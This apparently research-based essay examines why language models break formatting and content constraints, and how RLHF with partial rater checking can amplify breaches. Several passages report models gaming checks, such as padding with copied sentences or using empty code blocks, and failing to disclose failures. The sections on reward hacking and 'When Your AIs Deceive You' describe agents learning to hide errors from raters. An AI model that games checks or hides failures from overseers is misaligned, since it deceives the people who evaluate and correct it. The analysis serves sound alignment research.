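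Models differed greatly in whether they disclosed their failures on constraints that were hard but possible. GPT-5.2 failed to avoid a banned letter 493 times in Vasileva's test, and 443 of those failures were refusals, in which the model called the task infeasible and used the letter while explaining why. Llama 3.1 405B failed 511 times and never refused. Only Llama's failures are instruction hallucination, because GPT-5.2 usually told the user that it had not done the task.

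### Whether the models are able to comply

Models fail to meet some constraints even with considerable effort. One prompt required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words, noticed mistakes and revised, but its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Two of the three pairs that should have matched were off by one word. This looks like inability, since the model's working shows that it understood the constraint.

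Llama 3.1 405B passed the same test by copying its first three sentences in reverse order after the fourth. The program checked only the word counts, so the repetition didn't affect the result. The constraint that required code blocks had a similar gap. Of the responses that passed it, 82% had empty code blocks, including every passing response from GPT-5.5. A programmatic check can therefore be as easy to satisfy superficially as a hurried rater.

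Inability is a weaker explanation for errors in simple counts. When the number of sentences or paragraphs was the only constraint, models got it right in practically every response. Across prompts of all lengths, they got the sentence count right 54% of the time and the paragraph count right 40% of the time. Models can clearly produce these counts, so the difficulty must lie in doing so while meeting other requirements.

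Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling a model to plan first made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise its answer raised full success by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Giving a model five attempts helped more, but only about two-fifths as much as five independent attempts should have. The models tended to fail the same prompts each time, which could mean those prompts were too hard for them, but a strong habit would produce the same result.

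The test conditions also cause some failures. With a longer output limit, Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of full success first fell below half at five constraints rather than three. The checking programs also make mistakes, and an audit of an earlier version with 30 constraints found that about 10% of recorded failures were questionable. The most common problem was a correct answer followed by a note such as "I avoided the letter 'j'", which contains the letter. Vasileva fixed most of these problems, but a parser for ordered lists still rejected some correct answers.

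### Valid JSON with invented values

Developers can prevent some format errors altogether. A *JSON schema* is a formal description of the fields that an output must have and the type of value each can hold. *Constrained decoding* enforces the schema as the model writes. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, describe the basic technique as masking: before the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), a program blocks every token that would make the output invalid. If *A* is the set of tokens that the schema still allows, the new probability of an allowed token *t* is

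$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

and every other token gets probability 0. If the schema allows five named fields and no others, the model cannot write a sixth.

The same mechanism can force a model to invent a value. Suppose the footbridge text contains no email address, but a developer runs it through a schema that requires an "email" field in email format. When the model reaches that field, it might assign 90% probability to "null" (JSON's marker for a missing value), 6% to an opening quotation mark and 4% to other tokens. The schema allows only the quotation mark, so its probability rises to 100%. The model then has to write something like "info@harrowstreet.example", and the output passes validation.

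The model's original probabilities favoured the right answer, but the decoder removed it, so the error did not come from inability, habit or any rater. The developer could prevent it by allowing "null", although the model might still invent an address.

A benchmark can catch such errors only if it scores the values as well as the format. Xu and colleagues score both in tasks about videos. Programs check properties such as JSON validity, and a language-model judge checks whether the content fits the video and the instruction. GPT-5.4 passed 92.5% of the format constraints but only 70.8% of the content constraints, and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on both. The format scores also cover length limits and fixed phrases, and a model can get content wrong because it misunderstands the video. Even so, a developer who checked only the format would miss most of these models' errors.

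Across the ten models, the pass rate for CSV (a plain-text table format) also fell, from 80% for instructions with at most three constraints to 61% for those with six or more. Constrained decoding could fix that drop, but not the content errors.

### Habits from training

A model might break a format rule because its training examples nearly always followed a different one. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inverse IFEval* by reversing common conventions. While working with the people who write example answers for SFT, they had noticed that these answers tend to be correct, readable and neatly formatted. Their 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, ask for the opposite, such as code without comments, deliberately wrong answers, or advice with no lists or paragraph breaks. A language model judged the responses and, after tuning, agreed with human experts 98% of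 the time.

OpenAI's o3 had the best English score, 75.7%. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth of 15 models on IFEval but near the bottom here. It scored 85% on code without comments but only 22% on unusual formatting and 22% on deliberately wrong answers. These tasks should all be easy for a model that can write good code, so inability is a poor explanation for the low scores.

Reasoning before answering helped. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58% on both unusual formatting and wrong answers. It also differs from the non-reasoning version in its training, but reasoning also helped when the researchers switched it on and off in a single model, Doubao-Seed-1.6. These results are consistent with a habit that a model can override if it reasons about the instruction first.

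Zhang and colleagues blame SFT, but they did not compare models before and after it. Raters also tend to like correct, readable answers, so RLHF could have strengthened the same conventions. A model's refusal to give wrong answers might even come from deliberate training in honesty.

### Habits from the conversation

Earlier turns in a conversation can also create a pattern that competes with an instruction. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to answer every question with a fixed phrase such as "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to answer "EU", and asked a new question. All 13 models can write "USA", so inability cannot explain a failure.

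Averaged over five instructions of this kind and all conversation lengths, instruction-following rates ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Four models, including GPT-5.2 without reasoning, followed the instruction at most half the time after a single contrary turn. Scores on IFBench and on a test of difficult science questions did not significantly predict these rates.

Models did better when the task called for full answers, such as translating each question into Russian after a series of French translations, with rates from 4% to 70%. Follow-up tests on three models suggest that models are less likely to copy the pattern when earlier answers vary than when they repeat a single word. Realistic conversations should therefore be less vulnerable than the 1% figure implies.

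Reasoning raised Hermes-4 70B's average from 2% to 68% on the fixed phrases, but some failures remained. In one case, its reasoning ended with the conclusion that every answer should be "USA", but its answer was "EU". In another, its reasoning treated the user's request for Russian as a mistake because the earlier answers were in French. The second failure is closer to a misunderstanding, since a long run of French answers with no complaint is some evidence that the user wants French.

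Compliance also depended on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when the phrase was true or friendly ("I love being helpful") and 6% when it was false or hostile. Its training seems to have made some phrases much easier to keep using than others.

Camassa and Shiller also compared three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. After SFT, the model followed the full-answer instructions 4% of the time. Adding DPO raised this to 22%, and a further stage that used verifiable rewards (rewards from programmatic checks) made no difference. The gain from DPO counts against any claim that preference training generally harms instruction following. But a wrong word in place of "USA" is obvious, so the result is weak evidence about faults that raters struggle to see.

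### Obeying a trivial ban and losing the content

An answer can also satisfy the checkable part of a request while doing the rest badly. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues took 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis, and added bans on things such as commas, colons, bullet points and the word "the". The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4o rated their answers between 17% and 48% less comprehensive than answers written without the bans, depending on the model.

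The constrained answers lost content as well as words, keeping only about half of the factual claims in the originals in a sample from three models. Ten human evaluators also found that the answers declined more in information than in readability. Such answers would still pass IFEval's no-comma check.

The models could mostly obey the ban without shortening their answers so much. When the researchers let them answer freely and then rewrite the answer without the banned item, Llama 3.1 8B kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to obey the ban from the start. Mistral 7B improved from 52% to 91%. Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 59%, and 40% when the ban was on commas, so part of its loss may come from being unable to write a full-length answer without the banned item.

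The researchers then ran the same test on the base versions of these three models, which had no instruction tuning (training on example answers, often followed by preference training).

| Model family | Change in comprehensiveness, base model | Change, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | −48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning ties a model's thoroughness to a few standard templates, so that banning a common token leaves it without a plan for a full answer. The contrast between tuned and base models is convincing for Qwen and less so for Mistral. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their unconstrained answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models. Because "tuning" covers both SFT and preference training, the comparison cannot show whether raters'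 preferences contributed to the effect.

When GPT-4o mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the measured drop was 3.5%, but when it compared each pair side by side, the drop was 23%. An answer without commas seems fine in isolation because a reader can't tell from it what is missing. RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which should help raters notice lost content, as long as one of the answers is complete.

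### Which failures need no explanation from raters

Inability best explains why models fail on exact word counts and sentence-length patterns, where they err even after visible effort. It probably also explains much of the decline in performance when there are many constraints, though longer output limits help, so some of those failures come from the test conditions. Habit explains why a model copies "EU" after being told to write "USA", and it is the most likely cause of failures on reversed conventions. The schema caused the invented email address.

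How hard an instruction is to check is central to the RLHF hypothesis, but it does not predict these failures well. A rater can count paragraphs at a glance but would need several minutes to confirm that no pair of words appears twice in an essay. If models failed mainly where raters cannot easily check, they should do better on paragraphs. Yet in Vasileva's test they met the paragraph constraint 40% of the time across all prompts and the word-pair constraint 52%. Adding constraints also reduced compliance with the paragraph constraint far more. However, this is a weak test of what models learned from raters' judgements, because raters have probably seen very few requests to avoid repeated word pairs.

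Inability and habit explain why a model breaks a constraint, but not why it doesn't report the failure. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B both struggled to avoid a banned letter, but only GPT-5.2 regularly reported this. Vasileva suggests that RLHF may have shaped when models refuse, but does not test the idea. If raters scored a confident answer with an unnoticed fault higher than an honest admission of failure, a model could learn not to disclose that it can't meet a constraint.

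## How incomplete checking could teach apparent compliance

Raters who never favour a breach they notice could still train a model to break a constraint if they miss enough breaches in answers that otherwise look good. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how many would be enough, but it is not evidence about real raters.

### Raters who check some of the time

Suppose a rater compares two five-field answers about the Harrow Street footbridge. One gives only stated claims. The other swaps one of them for the inferred reason for the closure, and on a quick reading it looks better by an amount *d*, on the same scale as a reward model's scores. With probability *q*, the rater compares the fields with the text, finds the breach and lowers that answer's score by *v*. If σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, the non-compliant answer wins with probability

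$$P = q\,\sigma(d-v) + (1-q)\,\sigma(d)$$

With *d* = 1 and *v* = 3, a rater who does not check picks the non-compliant answer 73% of the time, and a rater who checks picks it 12% of the time. It therefore wins 61% of comparisons if raters check a fifth of them, and 36% if they check three-fifths. It wins exactly half when *q* equals

$$q^* = \frac{\sigma(d)-\tfrac{1}{2}}{\sigma(d)-\sigma(d-v)}$$

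which is about 0.38 for these values. So raters don't have to catch every breach, or even most of them. If they check 45% of comparisons, they miss more than half of the breaches and still prefer the compliant answer overall.

A harsher penalty cannot fully replace checking. Even if raters rejected every breach they found, they would have to check 32% of comparisons to stop favoring breaches overall. A more attractive breach raises this threshold, which is 62% when *d* = 2 and *v* = 3. If *v* is smaller than *d*, no amount of checking is enough, because raters who know that the reason is inferred still prefer the answer that includes it.

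Longer instructions make the threshold harder to reach. A rater who has time to check two randomly chosen constraints checks 40% of the constraints in a five-constraint instruction but 33% in a six-constraint one.

More raters would not solve the problem, because they would only make the estimate of the biased average more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a similar formula to study whether stress changes what raters prefer. If the probability of a preference shifts by δ in a fraction *f* of comparisons, the average shifts by *f*δ, however many raters there are. In the footbridge case, *f* is the share of comparisons that nobody checks and δ is the 61-point difference that checking makes.

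Agreement between raters would not reveal the bias either. Two raters who always check agree on 79% of comparisons when *d* = 1 and *v* = 3. Two raters who never check agree just as often when *d* = 2, but mostly on the wrong answer.

### How optimization enlarges a small preference

A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the non-compliant answer a lead of log(*P*/(1 − *P*)). The lead is 0.44 when raters check 20% of comparisons and −0.56 when they check 60%. If training reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, it multiplies the SFT model's odds of a non-compliant answer by exp(lead/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

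Suppose the SFT model breaks the constraint in 20% of its answers, so the odds of a breach are 1 to 4. With β = 0.1 and 20% checking, training multiplies those odds by about 83, and the trained model breaks the constraint 95% of the time. With 60% checking, it almost never does.

| Comparisons checked | Non-compliant answer wins | Breaches after training, β = 1 | Breaches after training, β = 0.1 |
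|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 61% | 28% | 95% |
| 30% | 55% | 23% | 63% |
| 40% | 49% | 19% | 13% |
| 60% | 36% | 13% | 0.1% |

With the weak penalty, increasing checking from 30% to 40% changes the outcome from mostly non-compliant to mostly compliant. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrative cases, a much smaller bias moves a preference from 50% to 53%. This shifts the reward by only 0.12, but with β = 0.1 it still multiplies the odds by 3.3.

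The exact percentages depend on the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. A developer who rescales the reward model's scores could therefore get a very different result with the same β.

*Best-of-N* selection, another way to use a reward model, avoids this problem. The system generates *N* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, so only the order of the scores matters. If every non-compliant answer scores slightly higher than every compliant one, the system returns a compliant answer only when all *N* comply. With *N* = 16 and the same 20% starting rate of non-compliance, it returns a non-compliant answer 97% of the time, however small the difference in scores.

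Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse both methods for a related failure, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. Their results apply to any answer feature that is either present or absent. If *p* is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature, optimization changes that share by an amount proportional to

$$p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

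where $m_1$ is the average of exp(reward/β) over answers with the feature and $m_0$ is the same average over answers without it.

Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), optimization can amplify only faults that the SFT model already has. If the model never breaks a constraint, the raters' failure to check does no harm. If it breaks the constraint in one answer in a thousand, optimization with a 20% checking rate and β = 0.1 raises that to about 8%.

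The exponential averages also give great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every compliant answer scores 0, while 90% of non-compliant answers score −0.5 and 10% score +0.5. The non-compliant answers score lower on average, and with β = 1 their share falls from 20% to 15%. With β = 0.1 their share rises to 79%, because training concentrates on the few that score well. A reward model could therefore penalize the typical non-compliant answer and still train the model to produce particularly convincing ones.

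### Paying for what an employer can measure

Economists studied a similar problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills the tests cover.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a worker divides effort between tasks and an employer decides how much to pay for measured performance on each. Suppose the employer can measure only the first task. If the worker does not mind risk, the best rate of pay for that task is

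$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the second task rises. When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the employer should pay less for the measured task than it is worth. When work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the employer should pay more.

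In some cases the employer should offer no incentive pay. Suppose a home builder's work is worthless without attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract then pays a fixed wage, with no bonus for finishing on time, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

The equivalent of a fixed wage is skipping RLHF and keeping the SFT model. In the footbridge example with 20% checking, that would keep breaches at 20% instead of letting them rise to 95%. But a developer usually wants RLHF for other reasons, and one value of β applies to everything the reward model scores.

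*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to language models. Wang and Huang assume that an answer has several dimensions of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the model has a fixed amount of effort to divide between them. They prove that if training makes the model respond to the evaluation, the model puts less than the ideal effort into the dimensions the evaluation misses.

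They also define a distortion index for each dimension *i*, which compares its influence on the model with its value to the developer:

$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight that the developer places on the dimension, $r_i$ is the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. If the evaluation misses a dimension, $r_i$ is 0. A constraint that raters seldom check resembles a dimension with a low but positive $r_i$. If λ = 0.5 and the evaluation gives such a constraint a fifth of the developer's weight, its index is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a constraint that nobody checks, so occasional checks would make little difference to the model's effort.

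Wang and Huang's description of the distortion as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug" suggests more than their proof shows. The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the SFT model, so it does not establish amplification, the fourth link in the hypothesis. A model could fall short of the ideal and still break fewer constraints than it did before RLHF.

The idea of competing effort also fits some constraints better than others. A model that must check each field against a forty-page report may have less capacity left for writing a clear answer. But leaving out a sixth field takes no extra effort, so the raters' preference for fuller answers can by itself explain why a model adds one.

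### When a proxy reward is hackable

A *proxy* is a reward that stands in for what the developer really wants. Reward hacking occurs when a model gains proxy reward in a way that does not achieve the real aim. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when this is possible. Let *J*(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns and *J̃*(π) its average proxy reward. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a language model's probabilities for its next words.) The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies for which

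$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{J}(\pi) > \tilde{J}(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible among policies that each clean a fixed set of rooms.

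The footbridge instruction works the same way if its three constraints are equally valuable. Suppose raters reliably check for JSON and five fields but ignore the limit to stated claims. If each model meets the same constraints in every answer, a model with a higher proxy score never gives a worse answer overall than one with a lower score. But the proxy doesn't reward models for leaving out inferred claims, so even an unhackable proxy can leave a constraint unmet.

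The proxy is no longer safe if policies can behave randomly. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen earns 2 true points and 1 proxy point. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, earns an average of 1.2 true points and 1.2 proxy points, so it scores higher on the proxy despite doing worse on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

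Since language models choose words at random, this suggests that almost any learned reward is hackable. But the proof covers simplified environments with finitely many states, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also includes harmless reversals, in which a policy with a high true reward scores badly on the proxy and training never finds it. Raters who check 20% of comparisons and raters who check 60% would both almost certainly produce a hackable reward, but only those who check 20% would train the footbridge model to break its constraint, and the theorem doesn't capture that difference.

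### Behaviour that raters cannot see

A rater could find the inferred reason by reading the text, but other faults leave no trace in what the rater sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened, such as a log of an AI agent's work on a computer. These raters form a belief about the rest and judge how well the agent did based on that belief.

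Let *G* be the true value of what the agent did and $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ the value that the rater expects after reading the log. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they depended on *G*, so it trains the agent to increase $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$. The rater can be wrong in two directions:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\mathrm{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\mathrm{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is how much the rater overestimates the work, and $E^-$ is how much the rater underestimates it. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a policy that is best by the true reward:

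- *Deceptive inflation*: the average overestimate is larger, and the work looks better to the rater.
- *Overjustification*: the average underestimate is smaller, but the work is worse.

The main example in "When Your AIs Deceive You" is an agent that must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package from Nvidia. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a setting that hides error messages. If the log does not mention CUDA, the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A rater who is not suspicious enough will rate that log above one that shows an error, and RLHF will teach the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation.

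Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is optimal for RLHF but not by the true reward with one that is optimal by the true reward but not for RLHF. They prove that the first policy must show one or both failures if what happens fully determines what the rater sees. The same argument covers DPO, which learns from the same judgements.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition of "deceptive" deliberately ignores the agent's internal reasoning. The word therefore does not imply intent. An agent can learn by trial and error to do whatever makes raters overestimate its work. An instruction-following model could likewise learn to add inferred claims without representing that raters miss them.

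Overjustification may also have a counterpart in instruction following. In Vasileva's tests, some models added notes such as "I avoided the letter 'j'", which make compliance easier to see but break the ban on the letter by naming it. If models learned in training to add such notes to reassure raters, that would be overjustification, but Vasileva's tests cannot show where the habit came from.

### Tedious checks and hidden behaviour

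The paper does not directly cover a rater who is too hurried to read most of a forty-page source. Emmons told Filan that limited reasoning was part of the motivation for the paper, but added that it contains nothing precise about the subject. A fact that an AI system can compute and a person cannot is in effect visible only to the system. The paper's main theorem also assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. That assumption fails if a rater reads the source for one comparison in five, because the same answer can then produce different observations.

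When a constraint is tedious to check, a developer can raise *q* by giving raters more time, better pay or a search tool, and only has to raise it past the threshold. But raters can't find an error that the log omits, however much time they have, so the developer has to change what the log records.

The two kinds of comparison data also contain different information. Suppose raters check a fifth of the footbridge comparisons and record when they do. The developer can train the reward model on that fifth alone, in which the compliant answer wins 88% of the time. In the software example, by contrast, a successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the agent used the setting that hides errors. The rater's choices therefore cannot show whether the rater would prefer the agent to use that setting, however many comparisons the developer collects. Lang and colleagues call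 this uncertainty *ambiguity*, and show that it can persist even when the developer knows exactly how raters form their beliefs.

The researchers also tested a version of RLHF that takes the rater's limited view into account. This version found the best policy in three of four small simulations based on the installation tasks, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. However, the researchers gave the algorithm the simulated rater's exact beliefs, which a developer would not normally know.

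### Where the argument fails

Enough checking reverses the result, but the answers' appearance can also reverse it. If the compliant answer looks better, *d* is negative and even raters who never check will reward compliance. This might happen when an instruction asks for a plain layout and raters find that easier to read. With *d* = −0.5, no checking and β = 0.1, breaches fall from 20% to about 0.2%.

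If a breach doesn't change how good the answer looks, *d* is 0 and any checking favours compliance. With *v* = 3 and β = 0.1, checking 5% of comparisons cuts breaches from 20% to about 9%. Difficulty of checking therefore produces the effect only if the breach also makes the answer more attractive.

Vasileva's results on paragraph counts and repeated word pairs are therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seemed. A repeated word pair is hard to spot, but it probably does little to make an essay look more complete, so the hypothesis doesn't predict that raters will reward it. Inferred explanations and surplus fields are better tests because they add something a reader might want.

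The argument also assumes that the reward model can represent what the raters learned from checking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that an exact fit to one pair of answers is an idealization, since a single reward model has to fit many pairs. Suppose every rater checks the footbridge answers, but the reward model cannot detect which claims come from the source. It then has to score the answers on features it can detect, such as how complete they look. If complete-looking answers win more often across the rest of the training data, the reward model may still score the non-compliant answer higher despite the careful labels, and incomplete checking would not be the cause.

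Careful labels might even train the reward model to penalize the wrong feature. If the answers that raters reject are usually the fuller ones, a reward model that cannot detect inferred claims could learn to penalize fullness itself. That would reduce breaches but also lower the scores of full answers that comply.

A less extreme limitation of the reward model would weaken one of the hypothesis's main predictions, that failures are concentrated among constraints that are hard to check. Suppose raters check easy constraints in 60% of comparisons and hard ones in 20%, and both kinds are equally common. With β = 0.1, a reward model that distinguishes the two kinds would train the language model to break the hard constraints 95% of the time and the easy ones almost never. A reward model that can detect breaches, but not the kind of constraint breached, would learn from the breaching responses'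 combined win rate of 49%. Breaches of both kinds would then fall from 20% to about 13%. The prediction therefore holds only if the reward model has learned, at least implicitly, which constraints are hard to check.

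## What human raters and reward models prefer

In the footbridge calculation, which uses invented numbers, raters favour answers that break the constraint when they check fewer than about 38% of comparisons. Researchers can measure how often real raters catch errors by giving the same answers to crowdworkers and to people who check more carefully.

### Errors that raters miss when they look for them

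In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked crowdworkers to check chatbot answers for ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, acting beyond a chatbot's scope, repetition, refusal, broken formatting or length requirements, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. The chatbots' tasks were summarizing news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions.

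Two of these types resemble the faults in the footbridge answer. Its sixth field is a formatting error. Its inferred reason for the closure is closest to inconsistency, which covers answers that misrepresent or change information in the request, including any supplied article.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the answers by giving the models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Because the instruction might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group reported an error.

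| Tone | Inconsistency: crowdworkers / researchers | Factual error: crowdworkers / researchers | Formatting or length: crowdworkers / researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 / 14.6 | 7.1 / 12.5 | 9.0 / 4.2 |
| No instruction | 5.0 / 15.2 | 4.3 / 20.3 | 3.2 / 0.0 |
| Assertive | 2.6 / 19.3 | 2.2 / 24.6 | 2.0 / 0.0 |

In answers written without an instruction about tone, the crowdworkers found at most a third of the inconsistencies, even if every error they reported was real. They found at most 58% of the inconsistencies in cautious answers and at most 13% in assertive ones. They reported fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, although the assertive answers contained more.

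In the footbridge formula, an answer's appearance (*d*) and the chance that a rater finds the breach (*q*) are separate quantities. These results suggest that they are linked, because a confident answer both looks better and attracts less suspicion. If *d* stays at 1 and *v* at 3, raising *q* from 13% to 58% cuts the non-compliant answer's share of wins from 65% to 38%. A model that learned to sound more confident could therefore win more often with the same breaches.

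The crowdworkers did not under-report formatting errors, which fits the prediction that the faults raters miss are mostly those that take effort to find. But the researchers found no formatting errors in two of the three rows, so the crowdworkers had few to miss. Even if both groups reported errors at the same rate, they could have marked different answers.

The crowdworkers had little time to check each pair of answers. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 a pair, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than 2.8 minutes. In that time a crowdworker had to read the prompt, sometimes a whole news article, and both answers, then make at least 14 yes-or-no judgements. The instructions also asked crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

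These figures probably understate what a single rater notices, because the researchers took the majority verdict of about four raters, so an error that only one caught did not count. The researchers also acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers were looking for specific errors, and raters who only have to choose the better answer have less reason to look for them.

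### Errors that raters penalize without a checklist

A separate group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how many points each type of error lowered the score.

| Error | Reduction in overall score |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.95 |
| Formatting or length | 0.76 |
| Irrelevance | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
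| Factual error | 0.35 |
| Inconsistency with the request | 0.21 |

The other four types were very rare and had no measurable effect. Raters penalized breaking a format or length requirement more than three times as heavily as misrepresenting the source. A rater can spot the four most heavily penalized errors by reading the prompt and the answer, while the two least penalized require checking claims against an article or the outside world. So the ranking is roughly what we would expect if raters penalize what they can easily see. It also suggests raters would mark an answer down for a sixth field, at least if the instruction clearly forbade one, which makes RLHF a poor explanation for surplus fields.

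The penalty for inconsistency may instead be low because raters noticed some of these errors and didn't mind them. The regression also relied on error labels from other crowdworkers, and noisy labels tend to shrink the estimated penalty. Crowdworkers agreed least on factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most on refusals, at 0.94.

First impressions influenced the error labels too. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. More than 97% of the time, raters scored these mismatched answers lower, so they were paying some attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. A bad impression apparently led raters to see errors that were not there, and a good one might hide real errors. If so, asking raters about each constraint separately would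 reduce the problem but not remove it.

Raters also liked some features that make an answer look complete. They preferred longer answers until the text became repetitive, and their overall scores correlated strongly with perceived assertiveness (0.68). Telling the model to be assertive raised the average score only from 3.75 to 3.84, while telling it to be cautious lowered the score to 2.95. Part of that drop came from refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%. The preference for confidence therefore came mainly from lower scores for answers that hedged or declined.

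Hosking and colleagues suspect that RLHF may have taught Llama 2 13B to prioritize "perceived compliance with the prompt over genuine utility". They observed that its answers sounded more assertive than equally good answers from Cohere's Command models, and that its style changed more when the hidden instruction changed. Llama 2's developers trained it with reinforcement learning on human preferences, whereas Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores without reinforcement learning. But the models also differ in pretraining, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

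### Whether checking costs caused the preference

The hypothesis also requires that raters favoured non-compliant answers *because* the breaches were hard to find. The most relevant result comes from the crowdworkers who checked for errors, who also gave each answer an overall score. For almost every type of error, their scores tracked the reported errors more closely than the scores from the group without a checklist did.

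If raters reward instruction violations only because they do not check for them, a checklist should have this effect. But the same people reported the errors and gave the scores, so a crowdworker who disliked an answer could have given it a low score and then looked for errors to justify it. The checklist group also earned twice as much per pair, which paid for more time, so the checklist was not the only difference between the groups. Correlations with reported errors also cannot show whether raters had started to choose compliant answers over non-compliant ones.

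Hosking and colleagues show that raters miss errors that take effort to find, and that these errors have little effect on overall scores. They did not test whether raters' choices change when checking becomes easy, so they do not show that the errors have little effect because raters miss them.

### What developers asked raters to judge

A rater who notices that a reason was inferred and still prefers the answer may be following the developer's instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the instructions and selection methods that different developers have used.

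The InstructGPT researchers wanted raters to reproduce the researchers' own preferences, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers (2022) let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. DeepMind's researchers (2022) asked raters whether answers violated specific rules, such as a ban on giving financial advice.

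Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters could have. Under the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. Under the *evidence* model, they provide independent evidence about a fact or the community's views. Under the *authority* model, they have some right to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

The role determines whether a preference for the six-field footbridge answer is a mistake. If the designers wanted strict compliance, a rater who extends their judgement should reject the answer. If the rater's job is to supply evidence about whether the answer has five fields, a preference for the fuller answer is simply bad evidence. But if raters have authority over the system's behaviour, an informed preference for six fields could be a legitimate decision, and a model that adds the field would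 have learned what it was supposed to learn. (The user who asked for five may disagree.)

Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. The InstructGPT guidelines told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards. The resulting data may mix all three. He suggests that this partly explains why raters often disagree, and recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own instructions and raters. Developers could also ask raters directly whether an answer breaks a constraint, as DeepMind did for its rules, and use their replies in the reward.

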